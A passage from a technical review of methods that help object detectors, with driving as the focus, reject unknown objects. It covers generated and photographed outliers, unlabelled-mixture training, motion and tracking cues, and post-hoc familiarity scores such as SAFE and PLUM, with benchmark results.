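| DINO-DETR (Swin-L), painted objects | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Grounding DINO, painted objects | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The DINO-DETR detectors have a fixed class list and need no text prompt, yet they match or beat the model that checked their training labels. The test objects are also real hazards in street scenes, so the results are more relevant to driving than those on COCO photographs. But they can't be compared with STUD's results, because they measure how well a detector finds unknown objects, not how well it rejects wrong labels.

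### Photographs of lookalikes

Existing photographs can also supply unknowns, instead of painted ones. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) selected about 2,000 images from Caltech 256, a collection of photographs that each centre on one object. They used a language model's suggestions to choose categories that resemble the known classes without belonging to them. They then gave already trained detectors another 20 rounds of training on these images and the original training data, treating everything in the new images as background.

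The test set has 1,000 images of objects similar to the known classes ("near") and 1,000 of dissimilar objects or plain background ("far"). None of these images is supposed to contain a known object, so every box the detector outputs counts as a false detection. The table gives the number of false detections before and after the extra training. YOLOv10 is a fast detector that finds and classifies objects in a single stage, and RT-DETR is a detector that uses a transformer.

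| Detector | BDD100K: near | BDD100K: far | Pascal VOC: near | Pascal VOC: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 → 133 | 666 → 85 | 946 → 326 | 440 → 131 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 → 394 | 1,634 → 242 | 2,150 → 1,201 | 1,335 → 596 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 → 967 | 1,220 → 426 | 2,311 → 964 | 1,589 → 966 |

For the BDD100K version of YOLOv10, extra training cut false detections by 81% on the near set and 87% on the far set, and lowered mAP by about one point. Adding a filter to the original detector, without extra training, left 363 false detections on the near set and 371 on the far set. Combining the filter with the extra training left 80 and 47.

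A detector that became less confident about everything would also produce fewer false boxes. Wu and colleagues checked the known objects that such a detector would miss first, small ones and partly hidden ones, and found that recall barely changed. This is only partly reassuring because, as they point out, the detector was already poor at finding these objects.

All three detectors improved more with BDD100K as the known classes than with Pascal VOC. This may be because the Caltech pictures and the test images are both everyday photographs, while BDD100K shows only streets. A BDD100K detector could therefore avoid many false detections by learning to ignore anything that isn't in a street scene. This would help less with Pascal VOC, where the known objects also appear in everyday photographs. If the BDD100K detectors did learn this, the extra training would help less with a deer on a real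 road. Repeating the test with unknown objects in street scenes would check this explanation.

The shortcut would also explain an apparent conflict with SyncOOD, where pictures of isolated objects made poor outliers. Liu and colleagues ran that test with Pascal VOC, so the surroundings were a weaker clue to whether an object was known.

Wu and colleagues' measure also gives a detector a better score for ignoring unknown objects completely, which is the failure Ilyas and colleagues set out to fix.

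### How close should an outlier be to the known classes?

Most of these methods aim for outliers near the known classes. Kumar and colleagues criticise STUD because its mined regions may lie too far from those classes. They don't measure this, but the criticism is plausible, since STUD gives the most weight to the candidates that differ most from the known object.

Several experiments varied the distance directly. In DFDD, the strongest of the five blurs controls how far the outliers move from the original features. FPR95 was 36.7% when this blur was weak, 30.7% when it was medium and 32.4% when it was strong. SyncOOD's FPR95 on Pascal VOC and COCO was 36.4% when the similarity filter chose the painted objects and 39.3% when the same number were picked at random.

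Kumar and colleagues also tried moving every outlier to the edge of the known classes, where its density matched that of the least likely known object. The best FPR95 with this change was 47.2%, compared with 44.2% for standard FFS, whose outliers lie at varying distances. So it may help to include some outliers farther away.

Wu and colleagues compared training on the photo categories whose names were closest in meaning to each known class with training on those that were farthest. The original detector made 770 false detections on the near set. Training on the closest categories reduced that to 143, and training on the farthest reduced it to 226. The closest categories also lowered mAP more, from 26.3% to 24.6%, compared with 25.2% for the farthest. When they ranked the categories by appearance instead of by name, the closest and farthest gave almost the same number of false detections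 on the near set (233 and 239).

Moderately close outliers therefore seem to work best, which is consistent with STUD's selection of proposals with moderate energy. But how close they are usually matters much less than having outliers at all. Even the least similar photographs removed 71% of the false detections.

### Realism, variety and labour

Developers can check painted objects and photographs by eye, which they can't do with feature vectors. But realism by itself doesn't seem to improve the results. SyncOOD's separate pictures were of high visual quality, yet they led to an FPR95 of 52.0%, about the same as the 50.9% that SAFE's altered photographs gave with the same detector.

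Variety also matters less than one might expect. Increasing SyncOOD's painted images from 2,000 to 14,000 improved FPR95 by only one point, and eight new objects per known class worked no better than three. Ilyas and colleagues removed 20 of their 90 object types, choosing ones that appear in the test images, and average precision for the ResNet-50 detector fell by at most 1.5 points. Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost slightly more when they removed 20 types that appear in none of the tests. The detectors therefore don't seem to depend on having seen the particular objects they later reject. Ilyas and colleagues also got most of the benefit from a quarter of the edited images, with a smaller loss of mAP than when they used them all.

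None of these sources requires people to draw boxes around unknown objects, but they differ in what else they need. VOS and FFS need only the original training data. STUD also needs video, which is no extra work for a developer who already trains on it. Painting needs a language model, an image generator and another model to check the results. The regenerated cars show that this check is essential.

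Selected photographs need to be checked for known classes. If training treats a picture as background and a pedestrian is standing behind the unknown object, the detector learns to ignore pedestrians. Wu and colleagues therefore ran another detector over the pictures and discarded any in which it found a known class.

Photographs and painting have the advantage that developers can aim them at a specific problem. Wu and colleagues' BDD100K detector often labelled horses as pedestrians. After it was trained on 100 pictures of horses, its false pedestrians on about 900 other horse pictures fell from over 1,000 to roughly 300. Mining could fix this only if horses appeared in the training videos and passed the energy filter, which tends to discard objects that the detector confidently mislabels.

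## What other ways are there to learn about unknowns from unlabelled footage?

STUD chooses outliers by their energy, so it tends to miss the unknown objects that the detector mislabels most confidently. A developer can instead compare the unlabelled objects as a group with the labelled ones and treat the surplus as unknown, pick out moving objects, or follow an object from frame to frame. The first approach comes from image classification, and the other two come from research on finding and outlining objects. None of the experiments below includes STUD, so they can only be compared with it indirectly.

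### Known and unknown images in one collection

A classifier in use receives a steady supply of images that nobody has labelled. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, treat such a collection as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of known images, $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of unknown ones, and $\pi$ is the share of unknown images. The developer has a labelled sample from $P_{\text{in}}$ and an unlabelled sample from $P_{\text{wild}}$, but doesn't know which of the unlabelled images are unknown.

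Their method, WOODS, trains the classifier to reject as many unlabelled images as it can within two limits:

$$\text{minimise } A_{\text{wild}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{\text{in}} \le \alpha \;\text{ and }\; L_{\text{class}} \le \tau$$

$A_{\text{wild}}$ is the share of unlabelled images that the classifier accepts as known, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of labelled known images that it rejects, and $L_{\text{class}}$ is its ordinary classification loss. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and $\tau$ to twice the classifier's loss before this training.

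Suppose the collection has 900 known images and 100 unknown ones. A classifier that rejects 5% of the known images accepts the other 855. If it also accepts 40 of the unknown images, it accepts 895 in total. The first limit keeps the 855 from falling much further, so training can lower the total mainly by rejecting more of the 40 unknown images, without having to identify which images are unknown.

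This becomes harder when unknown images are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 are unknown, accepting all of them adds one percentage point to the total, which is easily lost in sampling noise. The WOODS theorem's bound on missed unknowns also loosens as unknowns become rarer, because the estimation error in it is divided by $\pi$.

WOODS uses the same energy-based probability $p$ as STUD, but a different loss. The loss for an unlabelled image is $p$, whereas the loss for an outlier in STUD is $-\log(1-p)$. The difference matters because most of the unlabelled images are known. With a slope of 1, STUD's loss pushes an image with an energy of −8 towards a higher energy with a gradient of 0.9997, and an image with an energy of −2.7 with a gradient of 0.94. Under the WOODS loss, the gradients are 0.0003 and 0.06, so training mostly affects the second image, which is less clearly known. The drawback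 is that an unknown image with an energy of −8 also gets almost no correction.

### When the unknowns in the collection match those in the test

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used half of the training images as labelled data and mixed the rest with unknown images at $\pi = 0.1$. These unknown images came from the same dataset as the unknown images in the test in one experiment, and from a varied collection of random web images in another. The table gives FPR95.

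| Unknown images in the test | Energy score, no outliers | WOODS, random images in the mixture | WOODS, same dataset in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.8 | 71.7 | 0.5 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN) | 79.5 | 59.3 | 0.4 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 35.3 | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| Textures | 79.4 | 61.4 | 17.9 |
| Places | 80.6 | 64.2 | 37.9 |
| Average | 72.1 | 54.3 | 11.5 |

Only about 30% of the average improvement remains when the mixture contains other unknowns. Training was half as long in that experiment, which may explain part of the drop but can hardly explain a change from 0.5% to 71.7%.

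A classifier can do badly even when the unknowns in its training mixture match those it is tested on. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested the same classifier on more random web images, the kind in its mixture, its FPR95 was still 55.5%. House numbers look alike, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from a few thousand examples. The unknown objects on a road are probably more like the random images.

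The researchers also validated their models on a separate sample of unknown images. A developer who has only the unlabelled collection would have to find such a sample elsewhere.

WOODS performed much worse in an independent test. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) trained a classifier on photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four of them diseases. The unlabelled mixture was about half leaves and half photographs of unrelated objects, and the tests used cars, textures and flowers as the unknowns. WOODS had an FPR95 of 60% to 86%. Energy training with the hinge loss, which used the same unrelated photographs but with labels marking them as unknown, had an FPR95 of 21% to 31%.

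Shah also found that training with the constrained method was unstable. An extra "unknown" class did best, with an FPR95 of at most 0.1%, although the same idea failed badly in the STUD experiments. It may have worked here because a close-up of an apple leaf is easy to tell from anything else.

### Filtering the collection first

In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) present SAL (Separate And Learn), which first picks out the unlabelled images that probably show unknowns and then trains a second classifier to tell them from the labelled ones. Du was also first author on STUD.

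SAL filters images by their gradients. The gradient for an image is a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change in the network's weights that would raise the loss on that image fastest. SAL trains a classifier on the labelled images and calculates the average gradient $\bar\nabla$ over them. For each unlabelled image $x_i$, it treats the predicted class $\hat y_i$ as the correct label, computes the gradient and subtracts the average. It then finds the single direction $v$ along which these differences are largest overall, known as the top singular vector, and gives each image the score

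$$\tau_i = \langle \nabla \ell(x_i, \hat y_i) - \bar\nabla,\; v\rangle^2$$

The expression in angle brackets measures how far the difference extends along $v$. Known images should have gradients close to the average, so their scores should be low. SAL sets a threshold $T$ so that about 95% of labelled images score below it, and treats unlabelled images that score above it as unknown.

This rule adapts to the data better than STUD's energy filter, which always keeps a fixed share of the proposals. In a collection with no unknown images, the rule's threshold would flag only about 5% of the images.

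But SAL also has trouble with confident mistakes. When the predicted class serves as the label, the gradient shrinks towards zero as that class's probability approaches 1. An image with a softmax confidence of 0.999 has a gradient hundreds of times smaller than one with 0.51, if their features are of similar size. If the network confidently classifies a deer as a pedestrian, SAL's filter would therefore treat the deer as an ordinary known object, as STUD's does.

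### What the error bound promises

Du and colleagues prove limits on both of the filter's errors. Under their assumptions, with a probability of at least 0.9, the share of known images that the filter wrongly flags is at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(8\beta R^* + c_1\sqrt{d/n} + c_2\sqrt{\frac{d/m}{1-\pi}}\,\right)$$

$R^*$ is the lowest average loss that a classifier of this design can reach on known images, $\beta$ limits how fast its gradients change, and $d$ is the number of weights. There are $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unspecified constants. So the filter wrongly flags fewer known images if the known classes are easy to tell apart, there is plenty of data, or the threshold is high.

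The share of unknown images that the filter misses is at most

$$\delta(T) + \frac{c_3}{\pi}\sqrt{d/n} + \varepsilon_m, \qquad \delta(T) = \frac{\max(0,\; 1-\Delta/\pi)}{1-T/M}$$

Here $c_3$ is another constant, $M$ is an upper limit on the scores, and $\varepsilon_m$ shrinks as the unlabelled collection grows. $\Delta$ increases with the difference between the gradients of the mixture and those of known images. Once $\Delta$ reaches $\pi$, the main term $\delta(T)$ disappears. The middle term grows as unknowns become rarer. If $\pi$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the developer needs 100 times as many labelled images to keep this term the same.

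A further theorem shows how these errors affect the second classifier. Its error approaches the lowest achievable if the filter works well and the known classes are easy to classify.

The bounds are more useful for showing what the errors depend on than for predicting their size. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training images, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is greater than 1. Because an error rate can't exceed 1, the theorem rules out nothing for such networks unless the constants are very small.

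With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and textures as the unknowns, the filter wrongly flagged 3.7% of known images and missed 30% of unknown ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 images were unknown, the filter would flag about 33 known images and 70 unknown ones, so about a third of the "unknown" training set would be known. If only 10 were unknown, it would flag about 37 known images and 7 unknown ones.

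SAL nevertheless did very well when the mixture matched the test. At $\pi = 0.1$, its average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the better of two versions of WOODS. Using the filter's score without the second classifier gave 33.6%. The second classifier can correct the filter's mistakes because the unknown images that the filter misses resemble those it catches.

Results are again worse when the unknowns in the mixture don't match those in the test. With the easier CIFAR-10 as the known classes, average FPR95 over the five test sets was 0.7% with matching unknowns and 7.5% with random images in the mixture. In a test on CIFAR-100, the mixture and the test used the same collection of photographs, but one used cropped versions and the other resized ones. FPR95 was 19% or 43%, depending on which version was in the mixture. Unknown classes are also harder to reject when they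 resemble the known ones. With half of CIFAR-100's classes as known and the other half as unknown, FPR95 was 29.7% for SAL and 41.3% for WOODS, even though the mixture contained the right unknown classes.

### Later work on mixtures

Most of the follow-up work changes how the filter separates the two groups. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) takes the median of the unlabelled images' gradients for each weight separately. It repeatedly removes the images whose absence brings this median closest to the average gradient of the labelled images, and treats the removed images as unknown. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the unlabelled images deliberately noisy labels and separates them by differences in loss.

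With half of the mixture unknown, Medix had an average FPR95 of 5.4% on CIFAR-100, against 6.7% for WOODS. Its main results tables leave out SAL, which averaged about 1.4% at the same ratio in the SAL paper. Medix's theoretical guarantee is also weak for realistic mixtures. Its bound on missed unknowns includes the term $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of images that are unknown. This term equals 4.5 at $\pi = 0.1$, and the bound is informative only if more than a third of the images are unknown.

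Abbas and colleagues object that the earlier experiments with WOODS and SAL assume a set ratio of known to unknown images in every training batch. A developer with an unlabelled collection can't arrange this ratio, because they don't know which images are which.

The two-part mixture also leaves out known objects in unfamiliar conditions. If the labelled images show cars by day and the unlabelled ones include cars at night, the night-time cars fit neither part, and WOODS may learn to reject them. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) tested WOODS on a mixture of handwritten digits, distorted digits and pictures of clothing. The classifier recognised 97.9% of the ordinary digits but only 88.1% of the distorted ones. The paper proposes a method that learns to classify known objects in unfamiliar conditions as well as to reject unknown objects. This seems essential for driving footage, because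 changes of weather and light are among the main reasons to collect more of it.

Unknown classes that never appear in the mixture also need separate attention. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples*, distinguish them from the unknown classes that do appear, and add altered copies of the training images to detect them better. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the mixture model to networks that compare images with text. The mixture there is a large vocabulary that includes both words that name known classes and words that don't.

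### From whole images to boxes

All of these methods classify whole images. To use them in a detector, a developer would have to build the mixture from boxes. Simply using all of the detector's proposals would fail, because most of them show road, sky or parts of objects. This background would form a third part of the mixture, larger than the other two. WOODS could then reject most of the mixture by rejecting patches of sky, while learning little about unknown objects such as deer.

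It would be better to collect only the boxes that the detector labels as a known class. These include both correct detections and the wrong labels that the developer wants to remove. The correct detections must match the labelled sample, so the developer should build that sample by running the detector on the labelled frames and keeping its correct boxes. If the sample used hand-drawn boxes, which are neater, the classifier might learn to reject untidy boxes instead of unknown objects.

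The theorems also assume that the unlabelled examples are independent. At 30 frames per second, a billboard that stays in view for three seconds produces 90 nearly identical boxes, which together provide little more information than one. Millions of boxes from a few drives may therefore contain only a few thousand different objects. Taking one box per object would help, but this requires tracking objects across frames.

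If these conditions hold, the mixture approach has one clear advantage over STUD because it can learn from the places where the detector is used. A fleet of cars in a region with many deer would collect examples of deer, though the filter may still miss those it labels most confidently.

### Things that move together

Motion provides evidence of objects without relying on a list of classes, because a patch of pixels that moves together against its surroundings is probably one object. Programs measure this motion with *optical flow*, an estimate of how far and in what direction each pixel moves between two frames.

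According to Lu, Hashmi and colleagues (2026), in *VVitCutLER*, early methods used flow directly to find moving objects. Their own system, VVitCutLER, finds objects by appearance and uses motion to correct the boxes. It turns raw video into boxes and outlines in four steps:

1. For each frame, several networks that learned visual features without labels divide the image into regions of similar appearance. The system keeps regions that the networks agree on and draws a box around each.
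2. It moves the boxes from the neighbouring frames (two or three on each side) by the average optical flow inside them, so that they line up with the current frame. It drops current boxes that match no group of moved boxes, and adds groups that the current frame missed.
3. A small network draws an outline inside each box. It learned to do this by imitating SAM2, a large model that outlines objects.
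4. The system trains a detector on these boxes and outlines, then uses the detector's own output to train it a second time.

As an example of the second step, suppose a dog's box runs from pixel 100 to pixel 160 in the previous frame, and the flow inside it averages 8 pixels to the right. The moved box runs from 108 to 168. If the dog is blurred in the current frame and has no box there, the moved box can replace the missing one, provided enough other frames agree.

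On YouTube-VIS, a detector trained on these pseudo-labels reached a box mAP of 28.7%, compared with 21.2% for VoteCut, the appearance-only method that supplies the first step. The detector has no class names, so the score measures only how well it finds objects.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from motion. When Lu and colleagues kept the motion-corrected boxes but used SAM2 to draw the outlines, mAP after the first round was 21.1%, almost the same as VoteCut's 21.0%. On DAVIS, a smaller set of videos, the method with the same change still scored higher than VoteCut, 8.9% to 3.4%.

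In a comparison of complete video systems, FlowCut had the highest average precision of those listed, at 18.0%. VVitCutLER reached 13.1%, slightly better than the image-based CutLER at 12.8%. MotionGroup, an early method that groups pixels by motion, reached only 0.2%. Although these figures come from the original papers, which used different parts of the dataset, motion alone was clearly a poor way to find objects in these videos.

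A developer could get unknown objects from such a system by removing every box that overlaps a detection of a known class and using the rest as pseudo-labels or as candidates for STUD. Some of these boxes would show objects that the region proposal network overlooks, which STUD can't collect. But many would show parts of objects or known objects that the detector missed. Lu and colleagues don't test this use.

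### Why parked objects escape

A sofa lying on the road doesn't move, so a method that looks only for independent motion won't find it. VideoCut, a variant that Lu and colleagues tried, deliberately deletes such objects. It calculates the average flow in each region and marks the region as background if the flow stays low over several frames. If a region is marked repeatedly, VideoCut removes it from all later frames. On DAVIS, VideoCut reached a final box mAP of 5.2%, compared with 10.3% for VoteCut. Lu and colleagues mainly blame errors in the flow, so the deletions may explain only part of the gap.

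Motion is even harder to use when the camera is on a moving car. The sofa moves across the image as the camera approaches, while a car ahead travelling at the same speed as the camera stays almost still. VideoCut's rule could therefore delete the car ahead and keep the kerb. A program can estimate the camera's movement and subtract it, which correctly makes the car ahead stand out, but then the sofa has no motion left and looks like part of the road.

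VVitCutLER avoids this problem because its first step doesn't use motion. A sofa with a clear outline can get a box in every frame, and the flow only has to align the boxes.

### Following an unknown object through a video

A static object still appears in many frames. In *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval*, Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced the task of finding an unknown object in each frame and giving it the same identity number while it stays in view.

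The Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) dataset contains 20 real videos of a vehicle approaching obstacles such as bags, umbrellas, toys and scooters, starting 20 metres away. People labelled every eighth frame pixel by pixel, 1,129 frames in total. CARLA-WildLife has 26 videos from a driving simulator, with labels in every frame and 18 types of object, including dogs, canoes and traffic barriers. A third set has 44 unlabelled videos with moving objects such as dogs and rolling balls.

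Maag and colleagues' baseline uses a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They trained it to give uncertain predictions on objects from COCO. The baseline marks groups of uncertain pixels on the road as possible obstacles, and a second, simpler model removes those that look like false alarms. A tracker then links groups in consecutive frames if they overlap or their centres are close, and it can extrapolate an object's path across short gaps.

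The system had a pixel-level FPR95 of 1.26% on SOS and 1.38% on CARLA-WildLife. FPR95 here is the share of ordinary road pixels that the system flags when it catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, which is the opposite of its meaning in STUD. These rates are low, but roads cover 23.3% of the SOS images and obstacles only 0.21%, so about 60% of the pixels flagged at this threshold are false alarms.

The main tracking measure, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), adds up the errors over all frames:

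$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed objects} + \text{false alarms} + \text{identity changes}}{\text{true objects}}$$

A perfect tracker scores 1, and many false alarms can push the score below zero. The table also counts objects as "mostly tracked" if the system follows them for at least 80% of their frames and "mostly lost" if it follows them for less than 20%.

| | SOS | CARLA-WildLife |
|---|---|---|
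| MOTA | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Identity changes per true object | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Objects mostly tracked | 10 of 26 | 24 of 62 |
| Objects mostly lost | 3 of 26 | 8 of 62 |
| Average share of frames tracked | 56% | 54% |

The tracker rarely confuses one object with another. On SOS, misses and false alarms together come to 62 for every 100 appearances of a true object, so nearly all the errors occur in detecting the obstacles. Tracking can't recover an object the first stage never marks. For example, the system completely failed to outline the crutch in SOS, and it generally did badly on flat or narrow objects.

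The two columns aren't quite comparable because the model that removes false alarms learned from labelled obstacles in other SOS videos before being tested on SOS, whereas the CARLA-WildLife test used a model trained on SOS. When Maag and colleagues trained it on the simulated CARLA-WildLife videos and tested it on SOS, the score for outlining whole objects fell from 50.3% to 35.8%, and false alarms lowered the MOTA. A developer without labelled obstacles from the real camera can expect results closer to these lower scores.

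Distance makes the task harder. The outlining score on SOS fell from about 50% for obstacles less than 8 metres away to 30% for those between 16 and 20 metres. The SOS sequences average about 18 seconds, which suggests that the filming vehicle was moving at roughly walking pace. Fast driving would give the tracker much less footage of each obstacle. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, or 36 frames of this video.

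### Retrieving unknown objects for training

Tracking also helps sort the objects afterwards. Maag and colleagues passed a crop of each marked object through an image classifier, reduced its features to two numbers and grouped nearby points. They did this once with all the objects and once with only those the system had tracked for at least ten frames.

On SOS, the ten-frame rule reduced the crops from 1,437 to 888. Groups contained an average of 1.8 object types, down from 2.5, and each type was spread over an average of 1.9 groups, down from 2.8. The improvements were smaller on the simulated videos. Some of the discarded crops probably showed real obstacles that were visible only briefly, but the researchers don't report how many.

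The remaining 888 crops formed 24 groups. Someone could look through them in a few minutes, discard the shadows and known objects, and use the rest as outliers or as examples of a new class. This takes a little human work, which STUD avoids, but it lets a person check the examples, which isn't possible with STUD's blended feature vectors.

### In training and at run time

The mixture methods need a large collection of unlabelled examples during training, and the finished classifier then scores each new image separately. The system can reject unknown objects only after it has encountered them, recorded them and been retrained.

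VVitCutLER's motion step also works best offline, since it uses frames after the current one. A car could compute optical flow from past frames while driving and use it to detect a moving object that has no box. That would help with a deer crossing the road, but detecting a stationary object such as a fallen sofa would require another signal.

Persistence is also useful while the car is driving, when a system could combine an object's energy scores over several frames before rejecting its label. If false alarms occurred at random in 5% of frames, requiring three in a row would reduce them to about 0.01%. Real errors are less random, because a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next, and a deer that scores as a pedestrian may do so throughout. The ten-frame rule that helped with sorting would also delay the decision by 0.4 seconds at 25 frames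 per second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

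## Can a detector reject unknown objects without being trained on any?

STUD, VOS and the mixture methods all train a network on examples that stand in for unknown objects. A developer can instead look for a better *post-hoc score*, which measures how unfamiliar an object is to a detector that has already been trained. The score doesn't change the detector's boxes or mAP, and it works on a detector that somebody else trained. The energy score of an ordinary detector is one example, and it did badly in the STUD experiments. Newer post-hoc scores do much better, and some beat detectors trained with outliers.

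### Distance from the known classes

The energy score uses only the class scores. Other scores measure how far an object's feature vector, which the network computes before the class scores, lies from the vectors of known objects. The *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance from the new object's vector to the k-th closest of the stored vectors of known training objects. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) got their best results from this score with k = 100. The score makes no assumption about the shape of the known classes in feature space, but the stored vectors take up memory.

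The Mahalanobis distance, which also appeared among STUD's competitors, needs only the class averages $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$d(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Suppose the features of cars have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A vector 2 units from the average in the first direction is one standard deviation away and gets a distance of 1. A vector 2 units from the average in the second direction is four standard deviations away and gets a distance of 16.

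How well this works depends heavily on the known classes. With COCO images as the unknowns, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on a BDD100K detector, but only 58.0% on a Pascal VOC detector, not much better than guessing. The nearest-neighbour method varied less, scoring 90.1% on BDD100K and 84.7% on Pascal VOC. Its BDD100K score was higher than the 86.5% that VOS reached after retraining with outliers.

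### SAFE

Both distances usually use features from near the end of the network. SAFE (Sensitivity-Aware Features) uses earlier layers. Wilson and colleagues chose four in the ResNet-50 backbone where a residual connection coincides with batch normalisation. A residual connection carries a layer's input past the layers that follow, which helps to preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation subtracts an average from each feature and divides by its spread, using values calculated on the known training images. An unknown object has different statistics, so normalising its features with those values can leave them abnormally large.

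SAFE crops the four feature maps to the box, joins the results into one long vector and passes it to a small three-layer network, which outputs the probability that the object is unknown. To train that network, Wilson and colleagues made an altered copy of each training image:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is the detector's loss, and its gradient shows which direction to move each pixel to raise that loss. Every pixel moves in that direction by the same small amount $\epsilon$. The small network learns to tell objects in the original images from the same objects in the altered ones. The altered objects are a kind of outlier, but making them requires no unknown objects, and the detector stays frozen.

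With OpenImages as the unknowns, SAFE had an FPR95 of 16.0% on BDD100K and 20.1% on Pascal VOC, compared with 35.5% and 51.3% for VOS. On Pascal VOC with COCO as the unknowns, SAFE was no better than VOS.

The choice of layers probably matters less than the theory suggests. On Pascal VOC, a version that used 60 layers had an FPR95 of 48.6% on COCO and 26.7% on OpenImages. The four chosen layers were about 1 point better on COCO, well within the standard deviation of 3.8, and about 7 points better on OpenImages. They also keep the vector short, and they clearly beat 16 other layers picked at random, which had an FPR95 of 75.8% on COCO.

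### How PLUM judges a box

PLUM (Pooled, Leveled, Unit-norm Mahalanobis), which Lee and colleagues introduced in November 2026, trains nothing. It uses the output of the backbone's last stage, a feature map with 2,048 numbers in each cell. PLUM samples this map on a 7 by 7 grid inside the box, averages the 49 samples and scales the resulting vector to a length of 1.

The averaging discards the object's position within the box, so a badly placed box has little effect on detection. When Lee and colleagues shifted the boxes until they overlapped the originals by 0.64 on average, PLUM lost at most 0.6 points of AUROC. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which uses features from near the end of the network, lost 8 to 16 points.

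PLUM then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. It gets the averages and the covariance by running the trained detector on half of the training images and sorting the detections by predicted class, which requires no human labels. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features is hard to estimate reliably, so PLUM mixes its estimate with a simpler matrix that has the same spread in every direction. A standard formula sets the proportions.

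Finally, PLUM converts the distance into a rank. It sorts boxes into eight groups, by size (four levels, with boundaries where the square root of the area is 112, 224 and 448 pixels) and by whether the box touches the edge of the image. Within a group, familiarity can still vary with size, so PLUM fits a straight line to this trend and subtracts it. It then compares the corrected score $S$, where higher means more familiar, with the scores of $n$ known reference boxes from the same group:

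$$u = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference boxes scoring } S \text{ or less}}{n+1}$$

The detector rejects the box if $u$ is at most 0.05. For example, if there are 99 reference boxes and three score no higher than the new box, $u$ is 4/100, so the detector rejects the new box. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, $u$ is 0.002 for a giraffe that the detector called a horse and 0.92 for a real horse.

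### Why size and border contact matter

A small or cut-off box gives the network less information, so its features may look unusual even when the object is an ordinary car. With a single threshold for all boxes, these boxes account for most of the allowed false alarms, meaning known objects wrongly rejected. Lee and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of all known boxes, then looked at each group separately.

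| Comparison group for each box | BDD100K: false alarms by group | BDD100K: AUROC | Pascal VOC: false alarms by group | Pascal VOC: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known boxes | 0.0–36.6% | 94.4 | 0.05–20.1% | 74.2 |
| Same size | 3.4–36.2% | 96.2 | 2.5–6.3% | 91.8 |
| Same size and border contact | 2.6–5.3% | 95.9 | 0.8–7.4% | 91.8 |
| Same, with the size trend removed (PLUM) | 2.6–5.8% | 96.3 | 0.8–7.5% | 93.0 |

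A single threshold for all boxes on BDD100K therefore rejects more than a third of the known objects in one group and none in another. The overall rate of 5% mainly reflects small boxes away from the border, which make up 87% of the known detections. Grouping boxes by size alone doesn't solve the problem, because small boxes at the border still have a very high false-alarm rate. On a road, such a box could contain a cyclist just coming into view.

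Ranking within groups can also raise AUROC while barely changing the order of the boxes inside each group. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with equal numbers of small and large boxes. Known small boxes have an average distance of 10 and known large boxes an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown boxes of either size lie 2 farther out. If a known and an unknown box have the same size, the known one looks more familiar 92% of the time. But half of all pairs mix the sizes, and in those pairs the known box looks more familiar practically always if it is the large one and practically never if it is the small one. The overall AUROC is 0.5 × 92% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 0%, or 71%. Comparing each box only with boxes of its own size restores the 92%.

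The ranking guarantees a limit on false alarms if a new known box is statistically interchangeable with the 99 reference boxes in its group. The new box is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so its chance of being among the lowest five is exactly 5% (or less if there are ties), no matter how good the score is.

The guarantee doesn't cover the share of unknown objects that PLUM rejects. It also depends on the new boxes being like the reference boxes, which isn't quite true even on the benchmark, because the reference boxes come from images the detector was trained on. The measured rates of 2.6% to 5.8% suggest that this mismatch does little harm. Snow or a different camera could do much more harm, and a developer would need new reference boxes from those conditions to restore the 5% guarantee.

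### PLUM compared with training on outliers

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for a BDD100K detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. They ran the published SAFE network themselves, and its FPR95 on COCO was about 9 points better than in the original paper.

| Method | FPR95: COCO | FPR95: OpenImages | AUROC: COCO | AUROC: OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 60.03 | 55.95 | 77.47 | 79.23 |
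| Mahalanobis distance | 56.97 | 59.45 | 88.09 | 87.06 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.53 | 39.41 | 90.11 | 90.83 |
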